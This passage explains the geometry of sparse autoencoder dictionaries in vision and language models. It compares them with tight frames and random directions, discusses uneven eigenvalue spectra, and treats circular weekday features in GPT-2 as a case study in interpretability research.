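*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares an SAE dictionary with random directions and with an approximation to a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement with the lowest possible coherence. The SAE has 32,000 entries and was trained on the activations of DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels. The activations have 768 dimensions, so the load is about 42, and eight entries are active for each image patch.

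Training moved the dictionary from its random starting values away from the low-coherence ideal. Most pairs of directions overlapped only weakly, but strong overlaps were more common than among random directions. Some pairs were nearly antipodal and represented opposite properties, such as white and black shirts. Chance can't explain these pairs, since the largest absolute overlap among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions is about 0.21 (own arithmetic).

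A tight frame can still have strong overlaps, as the repeated basis showed. Whether a dictionary is tight depends on its singular values, whose squares are the eigenvalues of S and are all equal in a tight frame. For random directions at this load, the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.9 times the smallest (own arithmetic). The singular values of the DINOv2 dictionary fall off more steeply than those of either comparison set, so that dictionary is further from tight than random directions are.

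Fel and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's spectrum is uneven because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and an SAE that minimises squared error puts more entries where the variance is larger. Their method may strengthen this effect. To make the results reproducible, they required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, so the entries inherit any common mean and uneven variance in the activations. An SAE without this constraint might have a flatter spectrum.

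Different tasks also use different parts of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues found the 100 most important entries for each of three tasks: recognising objects, outlining them and estimating depth. The entries for each task were more similar to each other than randomly chosen entries were, and they lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, especially for outlining and depth. If the entries were spread perfectly evenly, no task's entries would cluster like this, but keeping related information together may be useful to the model.

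Fel and colleagues propose an account based on regions instead of directions, which they consider plausible but not established. An attention head, the part of the network that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, so its possible outputs fill the convex hull of those vectors. The outputs of several heads add up, so an activation is a sum of points from several such hulls. One point might place the patch near "rabbit" among animals and another near "brown" among colours. If this hypothesis is correct, the dictionary entries are landmarks in regions and don't have to act as separate features that avoid interfering with each other.

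### Shapes in language-model dictionaries

SAE dictionaries for language models are uneven as well. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the eigenvalues of the cloud of feature directions follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. Even a fairly gentle power law spreads the eigenvalues much more than chance would. At load 16, the largest eigenvalue for random directions is about 2.8 times the smallest. If the k-th largest of 2,000 eigenvalues were proportional to 1/√k, the ratio would be about 45 (own arithmetic).

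In the Qwen models, R_geom was also highest in the middle layers. This may have the same cause, because a few dominant directions can make leverages uneven once the vectors are scaled to unit length. But the two studies used different measures, so the agreement is only suggestive.

A power law also makes it hard to apply the method of Ivanov and colleagues, which groups features by the eigenspaces of S. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, there are no sets of equal eigenvalues to define the groups, so any division would depend on an arbitrary cutoff. This would be true even if the dictionary contained small tight frames whose eigenvalues blended into the decline.

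Li and colleagues found structure at two smaller scales too. Features for mathematics and code lie together in what they call a lobe, by analogy with the brain. More generally, features active in the same texts are closer together than they would be in a random geometry. At the smallest scale, some features form parallelograms, as in the old example of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen".

Such a parallelogram makes analogies easy to compute, but it also makes some combinations ambiguous. If

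w_king − w_man = w_queen − w_woman,

then w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man. At equal strengths, "king" with "woman" gives exactly the same activation vector as "queen" with "man", so no readout could tell the two combinations apart (own arithmetic). Real parallelograms are only approximate, which leaves some room to distinguish them. A network that only had to store features with as little confusion as possible would have no reason to form one.

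In the DINOv2 dictionary, the correlation between joint activity and similar directions is only 0.28, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance. The results of Li and colleagues and Fel and colleagues may be compatible, since the former describe coarse groups of features and the latter compared individual pairs. Fel and colleagues add that a positive link might arise in any linear reconstruction. The joint activity of each pair times the overlap of its directions, summed over all pairs, equals the total squared length of the reconstructed activations, which can't be negative. However, this sum includes each feature paired with itself, and those terms are always positive. The remaining terms could still add up to a negative number, so the argument doesn't fully explain the correlation (own arithmetic).

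### Weekdays in a circle

Some interpretability researchers conclude that superposition leaves out something essential about how features are arranged, because neighbouring directions in real dictionaries usually have related meanings. If directions overlapped only for lack of room, it wouldn't matter which feature had which direction, as long as the interference stayed small. On this view, a list of features and the inputs that activate them would be an incomplete description of the activation space, even if every feature had a perfect label.

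Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions, then rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. In GPT-2 small, the activations for the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did those for the months.

A circle like this can be a tight frame. Suppose the seven weekday directions share a common component with three quarters of their squared length, and the remaining components form a regular heptagon. The frame operator of the seven unit vectors has eigenvalues 5.25, 0.875 and 0.875, so they are not tight in the three dimensions they span. Without the common component, they are tight in the plane of the circle (own arithmetic). So a dictionary could fail every global test of tightness and still contain tight frames inside small subspaces.

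Tightness doesn't explain the calendar order, though. There are 360 ways to place seven days on the corners of a heptagon, not counting rotations and reflections, and all have the same frame operator, average interference and coherence (own arithmetic). The order must come from something else, such as correlations in the text or calculations like finding the day after tomorrow. Experiments by Prieto and colleagues showed that both can produce circles in small networks.

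The overlaps already contain all of this structure, including the circle, because the Gram matrix G determines the feature directions up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space. But a table of n² overlaps describes the structure without explaining it. The argument refutes the narrower claim that only the total interference on each feature matters, regardless of which features cause it. The frame potential depends only on these totals, so a theory based on it alone could predict how evenly the directions cover the space, but not which features are neighbours.

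Clusters might also arise simply because a model places texts with similar meanings at nearby points. Texts cluster by meaning, so the points would too, and an SAE, whose training resembles clustering, would put dictionary entries on those clusters. The entries then needn't be the units with which the model computes.

It is uncertain how common the ordered shapes are. Engels and colleagues looked at plots of about 500 groups of features from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from the larger Mistral 7B, and only the weekdays and months clearly stood out. They could only find shapes that a person can recognise in a flat plot, so they could have missed structure in more dimensions. Their search also depended on the SAEs and on how they grouped the features. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the known cases of curved and multi-dimensional features don't establish how common such features are.

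Even if many groups did form tight frames in their own planes, the groups couldn't all be independent of each other. Engels and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's features into 1,000 groups, but the model's 768 dimensions have room for at most 384 mutually perpendicular planes (own arithmetic). If each group needed a plane, many of the planes would have to overlap, and features would interfere across groups as well as within them, unlike in the toy networks.
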